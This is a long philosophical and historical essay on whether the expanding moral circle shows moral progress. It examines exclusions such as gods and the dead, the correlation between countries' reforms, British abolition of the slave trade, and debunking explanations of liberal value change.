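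Lewis's reply answers only part of the case about the dead. Those who think the dead can't eat have no reason to feed them, and a Protestant who rejects purgatory has no reason to pray for a bishop's release from it. But nobody has discovered that the dead did not want their wishes carried out. English common law limits how long a will can control property, and giving less weight to what dead people wanted is a change of values. The change may be a good one, since perpetual Islamic endowments, known as waqfs, tied up wealth in narrow purposes, and the economist Timur Kuran argues that they damaged economic growth.

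Prisoners stay on the list because everyone agrees that they exist and can suffer, so no new belief about what exists explains why a society treats them harshly. The case of fetuses is less clear. Gwern suggests that people who deny that a fetus is human have changed their view of the facts. But two people can agree on every detail of embryology and still disagree about whether a fetus has a right to life, so the dispute is at least partly about values.

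Anyone who uses Lewis's distinction must apply it to inclusions too. The end of witch-burning was an improvement in practice, but it can't count as evidence of kinder values. If some slaveholders sincerely believed that Africans could not look after themselves, then part of what changed with abolition was a factual belief. Sauer himself says that moral progress is caused in part by scientific findings that debunked supposed differences between groups.

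Circumstances can also explain a change in practice. The United States has not executed anyone for treason in decades, but Gwern attributes this to the country's security and suspects that executions would resume if invasion were a real danger. Removing every case explained by a change in belief or circumstance would shorten the lists of both inclusions and exclusions, and nobody has worked out which would shrink more.

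### Restricting the circle to beings with interests

Singer's defenders can reply that his thesis concerns impartiality between beings that have interests. Gods that don't exist have no interests, and neither do tombs or rivers. On many views the dead have none either, though some philosophers think a person's interests can outlast them. If none of these has interests, excluding them doesn't shrink the circle Singer had in mind.

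However, this seems to pick out the criterion by which the circle grows. A Roman might have picked another. In 44 BC, Cicero ranked duties to the gods first, to one's country second, to one's parents third and to everyone else after that. In much of the West, the claims of gods and parents have weakened since then, and perhaps those of country too. If modern readers prefer Singer's criterion because they live at the end of a process that favoured it, their preference reintroduces the endpoint effect.

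This suspicion is only partly fair. Jeremy Bentham wrote in 1789 that the question about animals was whether they could suffer. This was before Britain freed the slaves in its colonies and long before women could vote, so he can't have designed the criterion to fit those results. Anyone who counts every being that can feel must also count the tens of billions of land animals, most of them chickens, that people now slaughter each year, and someone who wanted to make history look good would have left those animals out.

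Still, the reply narrows the thesis to the claim that concern has become more equal among beings with interests. Lecky described what people actually came to care about, and most people have never used the capacity to suffer to decide what deserves concern. The narrower claim is closer to Huemer's P1, which is largely about how people treat persons. Gwern's material on torture and prisons is directly relevant to P1, but the loss of the gods doesn't affect it.

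### When a smaller circle is better

Sauer accepts that the moral circle has contracted and thinks that most contractions were improvements. He doubts that a converted church in a German wine village, where he spent a weekend with friends and their children, had ever given so much pleasure as a place of worship. Germany abolished aristocratic privileges in 1919, and Italy stopped recognising its nobility when it became a republic. Sauer is also wary of some expansions. In 2017 New Zealand recognised the Whanganui River as a legal person. He thinks this was a fitting way to honour the river's importance to the local Māori, but that there were less animistic ways to protect it.

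If some contractions of the moral circle are improvements and some expansions are mistakes, its size can't measure moral progress. We first have to establish which beings belong in it and why. This weakens the case for treating growth as progress, but it also limits what Gwern can show, because an exclusion isn't necessarily a moral loss.

Sauer also claims that people rarely withdraw moral status without good reason. He does not see the dehumanization of minorities as a counterexample, because it portrays them as vicious or disgusting enemies instead of as morally neutral. But Ruiz suggests that people have sometimes given beings negative moral weight, and have seen the destruction of enemy soldiers or swarming insects as a good thing. On that scale, a minority that goes from fellow citizens to enemies loses more status than one that others merely start to ignore. Nazi Germany stripped Jews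 of citizenship in 1935 and later murdered millions of them. A history of the moral circle that leaves this out has the fault Gwern describes.

Some moral changes neither add anyone to the moral circle nor remove anyone from it. Ruiz gives the example of societies that changed their view of certain acts when they stopped condemning homosexuality and interracial relationships. Defenders of the expanding circle could broaden the phrase to cover these cases, but he objects that "expanding circle" would then be just another name for moral progress.

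### Degrees and dimensions of concern

Ruiz distinguishes the width of the moral circle (which beings have any standing) from its depth (how much weight their interests receive). He pictures Singer's ideal as a cylinder, because comparable interests receive equal weight whoever has them. Most people's concern is more like a cone, with less weight for those further from themselves. Women in the past almost always had some standing, so much of their progress was a gain in depth.

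Width and depth can move in opposite directions. Suppose people in a village give their families a weight of 1, other villagers 0.8 and foreigners 0. People in a later city give their families 1, fellow citizens 0.4 and foreigners 0.1. The circle has grown from two groups to three, but the total weight has fallen from 1.8 to 1.5.

According to Convergence Analysis' *Moral circles*, concern varies along many dimensions, such as genetic difference, geographical distance and distance in time. A circle shows only one kind of distance, so moral circles can't always be ranked by size. One person may care about all animals alive today but hardly at all about future beings, while another cares about humans in every period but not about animals. Neither person's circle contains the other's, so neither is larger until someone decides how much animals count compared with future people. It is just as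 hard to compare a Roman who honoured his ancestors and cheered the deaths of captives with a modern donor to famine relief who can't name her great-grandparents.

Factory farming is especially hard to classify. One view is that farm animals were already outside the moral circle, so new methods made their lives worse without making people care less about them. Earlier farmers might well have used the same methods if they had known how, and crowds once enjoyed watching dogs attack a chained bear. But Deuteronomy forbids muzzling an ox while it treads grain, which suggests that the ox was thought to have some moral claims.

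The answer also depends on whether one measures attitudes or behaviour. *The hidden complexity of "moral circles"* describes Mary, who thinks animals' interests matter but eats them anyway, and John, who thinks they don't matter but is vegan because he believes that cruelty to animals encourages cruelty to people. Only Mary's circle includes animals if we measure attitudes, and only John's does if we measure behaviour. Many modern societies resemble Mary in that they have animal welfare laws their ancestors lacked but confine far more animals. Farm animals probably had slight moral standing before, and it has since grown in principle but shrunk in practice. A measure that records only whether animals are inside or outside the circle would miss both changes.

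### Where the series begins

Gwern thinks the story of growing inclusion requires cherry-picking if it covers more than about the last five centuries. Equality within societies might even turn out to have declined if the comparison starts much earlier.

Christopher Boehm, the anthropologist whose account Cofnas follows, argued in *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999) that mobile foragers were equal because members of a band joined forces against anyone who tried to dominate them. They might begin by ridiculing and criticizing him, then refuse to obey him or move away, and in extreme cases they killed him. The anthropologist Richard Lee found that the !Kung of the Kalahari insulted a successful hunter's meat to stop him becoming arrogant. Sauer cites Boehm when he says that every generation since the rise of large, unequal societies has tried to return to something more equal.

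Slavery may have risen and fallen in the same way. The Dutch ethnologist H. J. Nieboer, in *Slavery as an Industrial System* (1900), found that hunting peoples rarely kept slaves, while many farming peoples did. If early foragers were like the hunters he surveyed, slavery spread with farming, lasted for thousands of years and then became illegal everywhere. A history that begins in ancient Athens leaves out that spread and includes only the abolition.

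The choice of starting date can change whether equality appears to have risen or fallen. Suppose, using invented numbers, that equality among adult men scored 0.8 in forager bands, 0.2 in the Roman Empire and 0.7 in a modern democracy. Equality would have risen by 0.5 since the Roman Empire but fallen by 0.1 since the forager bands.

The evidence about foragers has serious weaknesses. Anthropologists studied mobile bands mostly in deserts, forests and the far north, after farmers and herders had taken much of the better land. Foragers with rich fishing grounds could be very unequal. The Tlingit and Haida of the Pacific coast of North America did not farm, but they had nobles and slaves. Nieboer treated the fishing peoples of that coast as an exception to his rule. At Sungir in Russia, more than 30,000 years ago, people buried two children with thousands of ivory beads. The children were probably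 too young to have earned such a burial, so some archaeologists suspect that they inherited their rank.

The equality Boehm described was mainly among men, and some of the same peoples killed newborns they could not feed or carry. The absence of slavery does not show respect for captives either, because a band that stores no food and moves often has little use for a slave. As in Gwern's reasoning about treason, people may refrain from something only because they have no need of it. The sanctions against bullies are better evidence of values, because people took risks to enforce them.

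Equality among men plausibly fell and later recovered in many regions, but nobody knows how widespread the fall was. Concern for outsiders may have followed quite a different course.

Starting near the smallest possible circle creates the opposite problem. Gwern mentions Stephen Jay Gould's argument that life may have become more complex simply because it began near a lower limit and could only move in one direction. Suppose a society's circle starts at the smallest size, 1, and each century a fair coin makes it larger or smaller by 1, except that it can't fall below 1. After two centuries the four equally likely results are 3, 1, 2 and 1, an average of 1.75, so the circle tends to grow even though the coin is fair. This could help explain Lecky's sequence if people once cared about nobody beyond their families. But forager bands usually include people who are not close relatives, so the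 starting circle was probably larger than the family.

### Scoring gains and losses together

A fair procedure would fix the list of beings, the measure and the dates before anyone saw the results, then record losses as carefully as gains. The question also has to be the same for both dates. *Expanding the moral circle* (Laham, 2009) reports three studies in which people who decided which beings to exclude drew larger moral circles than people who decided which to include. A historian who asked whom the Romans included and whom modern Europeans exclude could find growth even if the two circles were the same.

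The table below compares the Roman Empire around AD 100 with Western Europe today. The first three results columns score the duties that people recognise in law or custom, and the last scores what they actually do.

| Being | Duties to anything people believed in | Duties, leaving out beings people no longer believe in | Duties to beings that can feel | Treatment of beings that can feel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
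| Gods | Less | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |
| The dead | Less | Less | Not counted | Not counted |
| Slaves | More | More | More | More |
| Women | More | More | More | More |
| Newborn infants | More | More | More | More |
| Fetuses | More | More | More, late in pregnancy | Unclear |
| Convicts | More | More | More | More |
| Farm animals | More | More | More | Less |
| **Total** | **6 more, 2 less** | **6 more, 1 less** | **6 more, 0 less** | **4 more, 1 less, 1 unclear** |

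Some of these scores are disputable. The dead score worse today partly because Roman law protected a tomb indefinitely, whereas several European countries reuse graves after a few decades. Convicts score better because no European state crucifies people or has wild animals kill them in public. Fetuses score better because most European countries restrict abortion after a certain stage, while Roman law did not yet restrict it in AD 100. Nobody knows how common abortion was in Rome, so it is unclear how fetuses were treated in practice.

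Gains outnumber losses in every column, which counts against Gwern's claim that inclusions and exclusions balance. But the totals depend on how finely the list is divided. Listing Jupiter, household gods, sacred rivers and sacred groves separately could make losses the majority in the first column, and adding foreigners and religious minorities could make gains the majority again. Counting individuals instead of kinds would reverse the last column, because the European Union has about 450 million people and its farmers send several billion chickens to slaughter every year.

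Changing the start date alters individual rows. Starting the comparison in 1900, when most of Western Europe banned abortion, would move fetuses from "more" to "less". Starting with mobile foragers would remove most of the gain for slaves, because few such peoples seem to have kept slaves. Women gain under all four criteria whether the comparison starts in AD 100 or in 1900, so their case is stronger evidence for P1 than any of the totals.

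## How many independent cases of moral change there are

The worldwide reach of liberal change is strong evidence against a random walk only if many countries changed independently. If most of them copied a few leaders, or obeyed them, nearly two hundred countries may provide little more evidence than two or three.

Galton's problem is the error of counting societies as independent cases when they share ancestry, conquerors or influences. In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor read a paper in London that compared marriage customs among more than 300 peoples. Francis Galton, who chaired the meeting, asked how many of those peoples had arrived at their customs independently, since some might have taken them from a common source. Peoples that took a custom from the same source amount to one case, just as ten newspapers that print the same agency report amount to one piece of evidence.

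### The effective number of cases

Statisticians have a formula for how much information correlated cases carry. Give each of n countries a score for how far it moved in a liberal direction. Suppose that the scores all have the same variance, σ², and that every pair has the same correlation, r. If r is zero, the average of the scores has variance σ²/n, so it becomes more precise with every country added. If r is positive, the variance of the average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. A smaller number of independent countries would give the same precision, and that number is

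effective number of cases = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula does not give the chance that all the countries end up on the same side, but the following model does. History has no moral direction, and a country is as likely to keep slavery as to ban it. With probability r, all the countries follow a single leader; otherwise, each decides alone. Any two decisions then have correlation r.

Huemer's figure on abolition covers 49 countries. Nobody has measured how closely their decisions were correlated, so the values of r in this table are only illustrations.

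| Correlation r | Effective number of cases | Chance that all 49 ban slavery without any real tendency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49 | 1 in 560 trillion |
| 0.01 | 33 | 0.5 percent |
| 0.1 | 8.4 | 5 percent |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 25 percent |

Suppose a real tendency towards abolition would lead all 49 countries to abolition 90 percent of the time. If the correlation r is 0.1, the likelihood ratio in favour of a tendency is 18, and someone who started at even odds should be 95 percent confident in it. If r is 0.5, the ratio is 3.6 and the confidence should be 78 percent. Worldwide abolition is still evidence of a tendency, but much weaker evidence than 49 separate decisions would be. Adding more countries would hardly strengthen it, because with r at 0.1 the effective number of independent cases can never exceed ten.

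Some countries on a modern list of those that abolished slavery did not make separate decisions. Parliament's act of 1833 freed the slaves in colonies that later became Jamaica, Barbados, Mauritius and many other countries. Treating each of these countries as a separate case counts Parliament's single decision many times.

Real correlations also vary from pair to pair. If the 49 countries formed seven groups of seven, with a correlation of 0.5 inside each group and none between groups, they would count as about 12 cases instead of 2. A few societies with no links to the others therefore provide more independent evidence than dozens of neighbours.

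### Movements and countries that influenced one another

Huemer thinks it would be a large coincidence if separate causes had ended slavery, spread democracy and discredited torture in the same period. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster replies that a coincidence needs explaining only to the extent that the events are independent, and that these events were not.

The movements influenced one another. Slavery was often a racist practice, so its opponents shared much of their cause with opponents of racism. Decolonization helped spread democracy. In the United States, campaigners for racial equality and for women's rights both appealed to rights, and they learned from each other even when they did not support each other.

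Countries influenced one another too, by example, negotiation and force. The American Revolution set a precedent for the French one, and India's independence movement inspired others. Hopster's most striking case is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. Forty-eight countries voted for it and none against, with eight abstentions. They did not reach this agreement independently, because their delegates negotiated a common text at the United Nations, shortly after a war that most of them had lived through.

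Hopster concedes that this influence does not explain why the shared direction was liberal, which he attributes to other factors, such as economic change and people's desire to be consistent. His point about entanglement reduces the number of coincidences that need explaining from dozens to a few.

Huemer could answer that learning from others is legitimate. Most astronomers in Venezuela did not work out the age of the Earth for themselves, but they can check the evidence and would object if it were bad. In Overcoming Bias' *Testing Moral Progress*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that if people roughly know what others in the world believe about morality, they should learn far more from each other than from their own reflection, so moral learning should be a worldwide process. A realist should therefore expect a high r. Each additional country then adds little evidence for realism, though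 the correlation does not count against it.

How much a country adds to the count of independent cases depends on whether it could have refused to change. A parliament that rejects slavery after hearing slaveholders defend it for decades has used its own judgment, even if the arguments against slavery came from abroad. A government that signs an antislavery treaty while foreign warships are off its coast may not have changed its views.

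### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

The abolition of slavery is the best test of all this, because historians know in some detail who put pressure on whom.

Britain had a lot to lose by ending the slave trade and slavery. Between 1791 and 1805 its ships carried 52 percent of the slaves taken across the Atlantic, and its colonies produced 55 percent of the world's sugar in 1805–06. Parliament nevertheless banned the trade in 1807 and began to free the slaves in British colonies in 1833. Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), estimate that about 5,000 Britons died in the effort to suppress the Atlantic trade, mostly from disease, and that the effort cost an average of 1.8 percent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. By comparison, rich countries' development aid without commercial conditions averaged 0.23 percent of national product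 between 1975 and 1996.

Naval, diplomatic and legal spending on suppression made up only 0.05 percentage points of the 1.8 percent of national income. The largest items were the lost slave trade (0.55 points) and lost exports to the British West Indies (0.54 points). The total therefore depends on how much business Britain would otherwise have kept, which nobody can observe. It is clearer that Britain lost business. British West Indian sugar production fell by nearly a quarter in the 35 years after 1807, while production in rival slave economies more than tripled.

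These costs make it hard to believe that Britain acted from commercial interest, but they do not show that the British had come to care about foreigners in general. Kaufmann and Pape conclude that the activists mainly wanted to clean up their own society, for religious and political reasons, and that they won at several points because a mainstream faction in Parliament needed their support.

British campaigners expected other countries to follow their example quickly, but most did not. The United States banned the import of slaves in 1808 but did almost nothing until 1862 to stop slavers from sailing under its flag. From 1811 to 1850, slavers shipped an average of 525,000 people across the Atlantic every decade. Britain was the world's leading naval power, but its example and arguments did little to reduce the traffic during those forty years.

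So Britain bribed and coerced other countries to end the slave trade. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about 80 percent of the trade, and independent French and American decisions with ending the rest. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) sounds more sceptical, describing the naval patrols as at best modestly successful. They captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, only about 7 percent of the number shipped between 1811 and 1850. Brazil's 1850 law against the trade mattered most. The two accounts are compatible, because Kaufmann and Pape count that law as a result of British coercion, which included a short war against Brazil that year. They say the same of Cuba's decision to enforce its own ban in 1867.

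If they are right, the end of the Atlantic slave trade is mostly one case that was imposed elsewhere by force. The end of slavery itself is less uniform. Cuba kept slavery until 1886 and Brazil until 1888, long after British pressure had stopped slave imports, and Brazil had a large abolitionist movement. But Brazilian abolitionists also argued that being the last slaveholding country in the Americas was shameful, so their success was not independent of abolition elsewhere.

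Outside the Americas, much of the pressure came through treaties and colonial rule. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021) describes a network of treaties against the slave trade that spanned Europe, the Americas, the Arab world, and East and West Africa, and could be enforced by military force. The historian Christopher Brown told 80,000 Hours that Western Europe's new identity as the part of the world that had abolished slavery became an alibi for colonizing Africa. Where a colonial governor issued the ban, its date is weak evidence of what the people he governed believed.

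### Restrictions that began elsewhere

Some restrictions on slavery arose without any influence from British abolitionists. In AD 9 the Chinese emperor Wang Mang banned the buying and selling of slaves, but withdrew the ban three years later. In the 1720s the Yongzheng emperor freed several hereditary groups from a degraded legal status, about sixty years before Britain had an organised movement against the slave trade. Neither reform ended slavery. China abolished it in law only in 1910, when officials were rewriting the legal code partly on foreign models.

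In 1587, the Japanese ruler Toyotomi Hideyoshi objected to Portuguese merchants buying Japanese people and banned selling them overseas. But when he invaded Korea in the 1590s, his armies brought back tens of thousands of captives, and traders sold many of them as slaves. The ban is an independent case of a ruler protecting his own people, but not of someone deciding that slavery is wrong.

Haiti has a better claim to being an independent case. Enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue rose in 1791, defeated the armies sent against them, and declared independence in 1804. The constitution of 1805 abolished slavery for ever. They did not need British abolitionists to persuade them that slavery was intolerable, and Britain had tried to conquer the colony and keep slavery there. But the French Revolution did help them by dividing the colony's rulers and spreading talk of universal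 rights. Haiti also influenced abolition elsewhere. France first abolished slavery in 1794 largely because of the revolt, and in 1816 Haiti's president gave Simón Bolívar arms in return for a promise to free slaves in South America.

A country that acted before others did not necessarily act independently of them. Denmark decided in 1792 to end its slave trade, fifteen years before Britain did, but Danish officials were convinced that Britain and France were about to abolish their own trades and would then press smaller countries to do the same. They acted early to avoid a clash at sea.

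Haiti, Britain and the northern American states all turned against slavery within about fifty years of one another, after thousands of years in which no society had made a lasting effort to end it. If each society came to abolition independently, the first cases should have been scattered across centuries and continents. The cluster suggests a common cause in the Atlantic world, such as trade, revolution or an exchange of ideas.

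### Whether abolition would have happened anyway

If abolition had a single origin and that origin was a fluke, worldwide agreement on it is weak evidence of where societies tend to go. It is stronger evidence if many societies were heading towards abolition anyway and Britain only determined when it happened.

Brown thinks that the changes were "very unlikely", given how the world looked in the eighteenth century. He told 80,000 Hours that earlier objections concerned particular practices and people. In sixteenth-century Spain, for instance, the friar Bartolomé de las Casas challenged the enslavement of Native Americans, but nobody organised to end slavery everywhere. Brown sees the start of a movement in the 1780s as the contingent step. Defeat in America had unsettled Britain's elite, and opposition to the slave trade became a mark of virtue. He thinks that once the movement existed, some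 law against the trade or slavery became far more likely, because campaigners kept trying until the politics favoured them.

Brown also observed, in Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, that people can hold a principle without feeling compelled to act on it. Many people who learned about the slave trade were horrified but did nothing. This is a difficulty for Huemer's account of abolition, which includes the premise that people tend to abolish what they generally regard as seriously unjust. If Brown is right, that tendency was weak until people had other motives as well.

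William MacAskill made Brown's conclusion widely known in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. He has put the claim cautiously elsewhere, calling abolition "at least arguably" a significantly contingent event (quoted in Just Impact's *Reclaiming Moral Capital*). According to HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023), almost all current scholarship on abolitionism at least implies that mass opposition to slavery was not inevitable. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* objects that MacAskill gives too much credit to moral argument and too little to revolution, war and the buying-off of slaveowners. That is a fair complaint about the causes, but it doesn't make abolition look more inevitable, since the American Civil War could have gone the other way.

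The oldest argument that abolition was inevitable is economic. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain abandoned slavery once it no longer served British capitalism. Kaufmann and Pape say the claim that the sugar colonies were already in decline has been discredited, and Brown says most specialists reject the crudest form of the economic argument. Brown knows of no slaveholding society in the Americas that gave up slavery because it was no longer profitable.

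A more plausible version is that industrial societies produce wealth, schooling and a large middle class, which turn people against slavery. Brown does not believe in a general law of this kind, and points out that imperial Rome and the richest countries of eighteenth-century Europe were deeply committed to slavery. But Rome had no factories or mass schooling, so its example shows that wealth is not enough but does not test the effect of industrial society. Brown himself says that the relationship between slavery and the Industrial Revolution is not settled. If he had to argue from economic development, he would focus on people rich enough to take part in politics but not rich enough to own slaves.

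The long absence of earlier movements does support him. Suppose, for illustration, that there were twenty large slaveholding societies in each of the twenty centuries before 1750, and that none of them produced a lasting movement against slavery as such. With no successes in 400 chances, a standard rule of thumb puts the probability per society per century below 3/400, or 0.75 percent. Even at that limit, the twenty together would start a movement only about once in seven centuries. But the calculation assumes that industrial societies are no more likely than earlier ones to start one, which is what the two sides dispute. Industrialization began only once, in the same country as the largest movement against the slave trade, so there is no second case against which to test that assumption.

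Brown's evidence therefore makes a good case that abolition could have come much later than it did. He thinks slavery could have lasted into the early twentieth century, which is a more modest claim than saying it might still be legal today. He also grants that nobody can prove what would have happened without the movement.

### Change without convergence

Galton's problem concerns how strongly agreement between countries counts as evidence, but on many moral questions countries have not come to agree. After reading Huemer's list of changes, Hanson wrote in Overcoming Bias that "What we've seen is change, not convergence." He saw no clear sign that opinions vary less now than they did thousands of years ago.

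Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev (2024) measured the variance over a shorter period in *Nature Communications*. They used the World Values Survey, which has questioned representative samples of adults in many countries since 1981. Their data cover 406,185 people in 76 countries that were each surveyed at least twice by 2022. They analyzed the 40 questions about values that appeared in all seven waves. For each question in each wave, they calculated every country's average answer and then the spread of those averages.

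The spread between countries grew overall and on 27 of the 40 questions, most of all on questions about individual freedom. Between the first wave and the last, it increased by 141 percent for whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94 percent for prostitution, 61 percent for euthanasia and 42 percent for whether children should learn obedience.

Much of the growth came from rich Western countries moving away from the rest. In their countries' first surveys, 39 percent of Australians and 32 percent of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. By the most recent survey, the figure had fallen to 18 percent in Australia and risen to 49 percent in Pakistan. Average support for the seven most divergent values rose in Europe, Oceania and the Americas but stayed about level in Asia and Africa.

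Between 2000 and 2020, support for the view that homosexuality is justifiable, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. The gap between them widened from 0.20 to 0.30.

Countries that joined the survey late might have made the world look more varied, so Jackson and Medvedev repeated the analysis with only the 33 countries surveyed in each of the three decades. Values in these countries were further apart in the 2000s and 2010s than in the 1990s, but no further apart in the 2010s than in the 2000s. Jackson and Medvedev also allowed for Galton's problem by adjusting for similarity between neighbouring countries, and they still found divergence. Geographical closeness became a better predictor of shared values over time, which suggests that countries were converging within regions while the regions drew apart.

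This is evidence against P2, Huemer's premise that societies are converging on liberal values, at least for these questions and these forty years, but it is not decisive. The survey did not cover attitudes to slavery or judicial torture, and countries' laws on both have clearly become more alike. Countries also disagreed about slavery for a time before they all banned it, so the present disagreement may shrink too if other countries follow the West.

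Commenting on the same results in Overcoming Bias' *World Value Drift*, Hanson half expects other countries to follow the Western trend, because the world's elites are probably closer to it than their compatriots are, and other people tend to follow elites eventually. If that happens, the convergence will be real but will add few independent cases, because it will come from imitation. The World Values Survey has called for investigators to join an eighth wave, planned for 2024 to 2026, which should help to show whether the levelling-off since the 2000s is turning into a decline.

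### What would count as independent evidence

Reforms would best support Huemer's argument if people made them without outside pressure and argued for them from their own traditions. They would count for more if they required sacrifice, protected outsiders as well as members, and lasted after foreign powers lost interest. Hideyoshi's ban did not protect outsiders, and Wang Mang's did not last. Abolition in Haiti required sacrifice and lasted, although the people who ended slavery there were freeing themselves.

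A society with a long separate history is still not an independent case of moral change if its recent history is shared with the others. In Slate Star Codex's *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015), a dialogue between two invented characters, Achitophel argues that China liberalized too, because Mao, though he killed on a vast scale, claimed to be working for freedom, and the fifteenth-century Yongle Emperor did not. Berenice is unimpressed by values that lead to so many deaths, and Achitophel turns instead to the many countries of the West. Even if he were right about China, it would not be an independent case, because Mao took much of his language of liberation from European Marxism.

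Researchers can use phylogenetic methods to count changes instead of societies. They build a family tree of related societies, usually from their languages, and work out where on the tree a custom most likely began or ended. Suppose twelve societies forbid slavery. If ten of them descend from one ancestor that already forbade it, and the other two each adopted the ban independently, there are three independent cases. In 2016 Joseph Watts and colleagues used such a tree to study human sacrifice among 93 Austronesian peoples. The method suits customs that pass from parent societies to their offshoots over many centuries, but it is much less suited to abolition, which spread between unrelated societies within a few decades.

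Societies that spent centuries in isolation would be the clearest cases of independent moral change. Hawai'i abolished its system of religious taboos, including the rule that women could not eat with men, in 1819, a year before the first missionaries landed. The change still may not have been independent, because Hawaiians had by then dealt with foreign sailors for forty years and had seen them break the taboos unpunished.

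The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand, were isolated for much longer. According to their oral tradition, a leader called Nunuku-whenua ended their wars by forbidding killing, and men who fought had to stop at first blood. No outsider persuaded or forced them to adopt the rule. It seems to have held for several centuries, until Māori from New Zealand invaded in 1835. The Moriori met in council, decided to keep Nunuku's law and did not fight back. The invaders killed about 300 of them and enslaved the rest.

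## Whether the process of moral change can be trusted

Some liberal trend may remain after all these corrections, at least for the last two centuries in societies with good records. Huemer would call it moral learning, but it is learning only if the process behind it is truth-tracking, meaning that it tends to produce a belief because the belief is true. The spread of a moral view is not enough to show this, since new tastes in clothes also spread around the world and we don't take that as evidence that they are correct.

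Knowing how moral change happens might also make up for a biased view of its outcomes. Someone who knows that a set of scales is accurate can trust its reading without a fair sample of past weighings. If societies changed their morals by a reliable method, it would matter less that conquest and lost records have left historians with an unrepresentative set of results.

Debunking explanations account for a belief without assuming it is true. They threaten Huemer's P4, the premise that the trend toward liberal values would be a large coincidence if moral learning did not explain it. If other causes would have produced the trend almost as reliably as moral learning, the likelihood ratio is close to one, and the spread of liberal values gives little reason to think they are correct, though they still could be.

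### What pushed values in a liberal direction

Huemer credits moral progress to reformers whose intuitions are less biased than their neighbours'. An intuition, in his sense, is how a matter seems to someone on reflection, before any argument. He needs intuitions because reasoning alone is not enough. Singer's reasoner can extend her concern from her tribe to outsiders only if she accepts that the tribe's border makes no moral difference, which logic alone doesn't establish. The best evidence for Huemer's account is still that reforms on so many separate issues fit together.

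Huemer's account is weaker on timing and on who counts as a reformer. Gregory of Nyssa, a bishop in what is now Turkey, condemned slaveholding as such around AD 380, and 1,400 years passed before a mass movement agreed with him. The account does not explain why the insight caught on when it did. Reformers have also been badly wrong. In the early twentieth century many American professors, doctors and politicians campaigned for the compulsory sterilization of people they considered unfit, and more than 60,000 people underwent it. Today people remember the abolitionists as moral reformers and the eugenicists as cranks, so a list of famous reformers makes reformers' intuitions look more reliable than they were.

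Cofnas attributes moral change to self-interest rather than insight. People dislike being exploited and resist when they have the power to. In 1780 an enslaved woman in Massachusetts, later known as Elizabeth Freeman, heard a reading of the new state constitution, which declared all men free and equal. She sued for her freedom and won. In France, Olympe de Gouges published a Declaration of the Rights of Woman two years after the revolutionaries had proclaimed the rights of man. In 1793 the revolutionaries banned women's clubs and guillotined her. If these revolutionaries had grasped a truth about human equality, it is odd that they applied it only to their own group. Huemer could answer that biased people grasp truths partially, but self-interest is a simpler explanation for why they stopped there.

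Self-interest explains demands for reform better than it explains concessions. Women who wanted the vote, for example, had to get it from all-male parliaments. To explain concessions, Cofnas appeals to empathy. He thinks it grows as police and courts reduce violence, because people who rarely see violence find it more shocking. He cites the philosopher Shaun Nichols, who found that medieval etiquette rules were more likely to survive if they prohibited disgusting acts. Since other people's pain also upsets us, rules against causing it should last once a society has adopted them. Cofnas admits that it is difficult to test directly whether liberal societies make their members more empathetic.

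He is more convincing when he argues that conduct can improve without a change in values. The American murder rate has fallen by about half since the 1990s, though Americans surely disapproved of murder before then. A Yanomami warrior told an anthropologist that his people were tired of fighting but could not trust their enemies to stop.

A realist might reply that empathy is how people perceive moral truth. Cofnas answers that empathy evolved because helping relatives and returning favours brought reproductive benefits. Eyesight also evolved because of its reproductive benefits, and we trust it. But seeing a cliff helps an animal only if the cliff is there, whereas caring for its young helps spread its genes whether or not the young matter morally. This difference favours the debunker, unless moral facts are themselves facts about such benefits.

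The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, whose theory Cofnas discusses, think human moral psychology adjusts to danger. Outsiders could bring early human bands disease and attack, or trade and marriage partners. Signs of danger make people draw the moral circle tightly, and safer conditions let them widen it. This explains the growing concern for animals better than self-interest does, because animals can't campaign for themselves. But as Cofnas points out, men oppressed women because women had less power, not because men saw them as dangerous outsiders. People in danger also don't always turn against outsiders. At Christmas 1914, British, French and German soldiers left their trenches to sing carols together.

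Hanson attributes the change mainly to wealth. He reports in Overcoming Bias that national values differ on two main factors, one of which is strongly correlated with average income. Nations score higher on this factor as they get richer, and a sudden jump in wealth brings a sudden jump in these values. He suggests that fear once drove foragers to adopt the stricter morals of farmers, and that wealth removes the fear. Within a country, people with these values are no richer than their neighbours, so wealth would have to act on whole societies. Hanson compares this to birth rates, which are much lower in rich countries than in poor ones, although rich people within a country have about as many children as everyone else.

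Hanson infers that wealth changes values, since wealth usually causes the things that go with it, such as roads and televisions. But values may also make countries rich. *Vindicating universalism* (Blunden and Lane, 2024) cites research on 74 countries in which tighter traditional kinship went with lower prosperity (a rank correlation of −0.37). The researchers thought it unlikely that prosperity had loosened the kinship ties. They argue that people outside tight kin groups deal more readily with strangers, which allows more specialised work. Even if wealth did change values, it might have done so by helping people learn, just as paying for telescopes and universities helps astronomers learn without making astronomy less trustworthy.

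Hopster's reply to Huemer about the coincidence of so many reforms relies partly on consistency reasoning. Someone who condemns dogfighting but buys factory-farmed pork has to find a relevant difference or change one of her views. Campaigners for women and racial minorities often argued this way, claiming rights that other people already had. But consistency alone doesn't determine which view changes, since the pork buyer could also stop caring about dogs. Hopster therefore adds that liberal norms help people cooperate in large, connected economies.

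Blunden and Lane object that large groups can also cooperate through clans, which favour relatives and distrust strangers. In a survey of about 64,000 people in 60 countries, concern for strangers was lower where kinship was tighter. They trace more universal norms to the medieval Church, whose bans on marrying cousins weakened clans in Western Europe. People then had to win the trust of strangers, and they lost it if they dropped their principles when those became inconvenient. The safest course was to hold the principles sincerely and apply them even to people they would never trade with. This argument fills a gap in Hopster's account, but it depends heavily on the history of one region. The pressure to be consistent produced reforms, but it also led Europeans who professed human equality to develop racial theories to excuse unequal treatment.

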